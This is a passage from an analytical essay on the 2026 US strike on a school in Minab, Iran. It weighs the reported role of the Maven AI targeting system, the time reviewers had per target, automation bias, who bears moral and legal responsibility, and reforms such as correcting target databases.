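The Pentagon's full inquiry began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon also delayed a separate intelligence review. The findings were still unpublished in late November. O'Connor writes that media reports citing US officials have attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI. The first two explanations fit what is known about the database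 and the analyst's note. The third is harder to assess without the document, and Semafor's sources had earlier blamed humans, not AI.

### The unknown part that AI played

Officials have confirmed that AI helped run the campaign as a whole. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. But this does not establish how the school got onto the target list. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon about that in March.

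The building could have become a target in at least three ways. Planners may have taken it from the database themselves and used Maven only to schedule the strike. Maven may have ranked the building as a priority, based on the false entry. Or a language model may have suggested it. The Decoder says Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing targets.

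All three would have led to the same strike because they all start from the same wrong entry, but they differ in how many other mistakes to expect. A planner who trusts an old record may cause one disaster, while software that ranks targets from thousands of old records can pass on every error in them within hours. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, made a similar point to O'Connor, warning that design flaws in such systems can easily cause outsized problems.

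The possibilities also matter for the people who approved the strike. They showed automation bias if they trusted the entry more because a sophisticated system had put it at the top of a list. If they would have approved the same entry in a paper folder, they were careless in a way that predates such systems.

False information can also enter at an earlier stage. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report, produced with the help of AI, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military in spring 2026, and the military began planning a response. An officer asked to approve an operation against that ship would have been fully in the loop but misinformed about its cargo.

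### Eighty-six seconds per target

O'Connor reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one person reviewing 1,000 targets without a break would have 86 seconds for each. To give every target 20 minutes, an army would need more people:

reviewers on duty = targets × minutes per target ÷ minutes available

Reviewing 1,000 targets in one day at 20 minutes each would take about 14 reviewers working around the clock (1,000 × 20 ÷ 1,440), or about 42 people in eight-hour shifts.

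The result changes completely if the reviews took place before the war:

| Time available for 1,000 targets | Reviewers on duty | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| One day, round the clock | 1 | 86 seconds |
| One day, round the clock | 14 | 20 minutes |
| 30 days, eight hours a day | 1 | 14 minutes |
| 30 days, eight hours a day | 10 | 2.4 hours |

The actual number of reviewers and preparation time are not public, so nobody outside the military can say which row is closest. Armies usually prepare fixed targets well before a war, and the Minab building had been in the database for years, so the 86-second figure is not evidence that anyone approved the school in 86 seconds. It does show that a military as large as that of the United States can review 1,000 targets carefully.

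The pace after the first day may have been harder to manage, because planners had to find new targets while the war went on. The total reached 13,000 after a month, or about 430 a day. Six reviewers on duty at all times could spend 20 minutes on each. But Feldstein told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

Several people had already reviewed the school building, but their reviews were no more independent than the three reports that misled Ray Ramos's platoon. Semafor notes that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the database entry unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. More time would not have saved the school if they had spent it rereading the same file. A reviewer was more likely to notice the play area in five minutes with a recent photograph than in an hour with the database.

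### Who could answer for the strike

A Tomahawk, the cruise missile that hit the school, flies to a place that people have chosen. The strike therefore does not fit Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons, because people chose the target, or at least approved it. Several groups of people could have prevented it:

- the analysts who reviewed the database entry and left it unchanged
- the officials who gave analysts a tool that could not send corrections to the database
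- the officers who vetted, validated and approved the target
- the commanders who decided how many targets to hit on the first day and what checks to require

How much blame each of them deserves depends on what they knew. An officer whose file said "naval facility" might have had no particular reason to doubt it. If the same officer had heard that many entries were years out of date, approving the strike without a new photograph would have been reckless. On Schieman's view, several people can be fully to blame at once, so the number of people involved does not excuse any of them. If the inquiry blames a junior analyst who happened to be the last to open the file, that analyst may become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

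The strike gives little support to the claim that only a human can read the situation. The analyst who saw in 2019 that the site had changed is some evidence for it, but other people looked at the same building and missed the change, and software can learn to find a wall, an entrance and a play area. The strike does support having someone who notices such things and a way for that person to be heard.

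The case also gives little support to Arkin, since nobody has suggested that the planners were frightened or angry. His ethical governor would have blocked the attack only if its data had described the building as a school. Software that compared old and new pictures of every target, or checked each address against public websites, might have saved the children. Such software would be a decision aid, and a person could have acted on its warning while still making the decision.

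Minab shows how little formal approval guarantees. Asaro asks for an informed human decision about the lives at stake. Humans apparently made the decision at Minab, but as far as anyone knows, none of them was informed that there were children in the building. Because the decision was wrong, the case can't be used to test the view that a correct decision is not enough.

The strike fits best with the view that commanders can be responsible for what they arranged in advance. The planners could have looked up the school, which had a website, just as the ship's captain could have looked up the airliner's route. If commanders chose a pace that left no time for this, it is fair to ask them why, even if they never saw the file.

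Legal responsibility is less certain. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that the school seems to have been the direct object of a precision strike rather than incidental damage from the attack on the base. The strike was a war crime only if it was wilfully directed at civilians or indiscriminate. The UN mission relied on recklessness. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that standard in the Galić case, but it falls short of the intent the International Criminal Court generally requires. Command responsibility would first require a crime by a subordinate.

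A person can answer for a decision only if others can find out who made it. The Pentagon published a redacted version of Fogarty's inquiry into Iran Air 655 less than seven weeks after the shootdown, but almost nine months after Minab it had published nothing comparable.

### Changes to the reviews

The Pentagon had cut back some of its checks before the war. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* carries a ProPublica report that the team working to prevent civilian harm at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had shrunk from ten people to one. The military restored a handful of positions during the war. Ten people could have spent the months before the war checking which schools and hospitals stood near military sites, though they could not have examined 1,000 targets in a day. In March General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands US forces in Europe, told Congress that the military has "a number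 of safeguards in the system" and tries to improve its processes after such tragedies.

NPR reported that by the end of August the Pentagon was exploring whether to restore part of its civilian protection programme. On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The deputy defence secretary has made Maven a permanent programme, which secures its place across the US military.

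Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, civilians often die because of false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies the military's existing methods can speed up that kind of error. He also said that militaries don't get features that would prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask developers for them.

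For Minab, the most useful changes would be fairly simple. An analyst's correction in one tool should reach the target database, and a target should lapse if nobody has confirmed within a set period that the site's description is still accurate. Software could do much of this and leave the doubtful cases to people. The international instrument that states agreed in November to start developing would probably not require any of these changes, because it concerns autonomous weapons and Maven leaves the attack to people.
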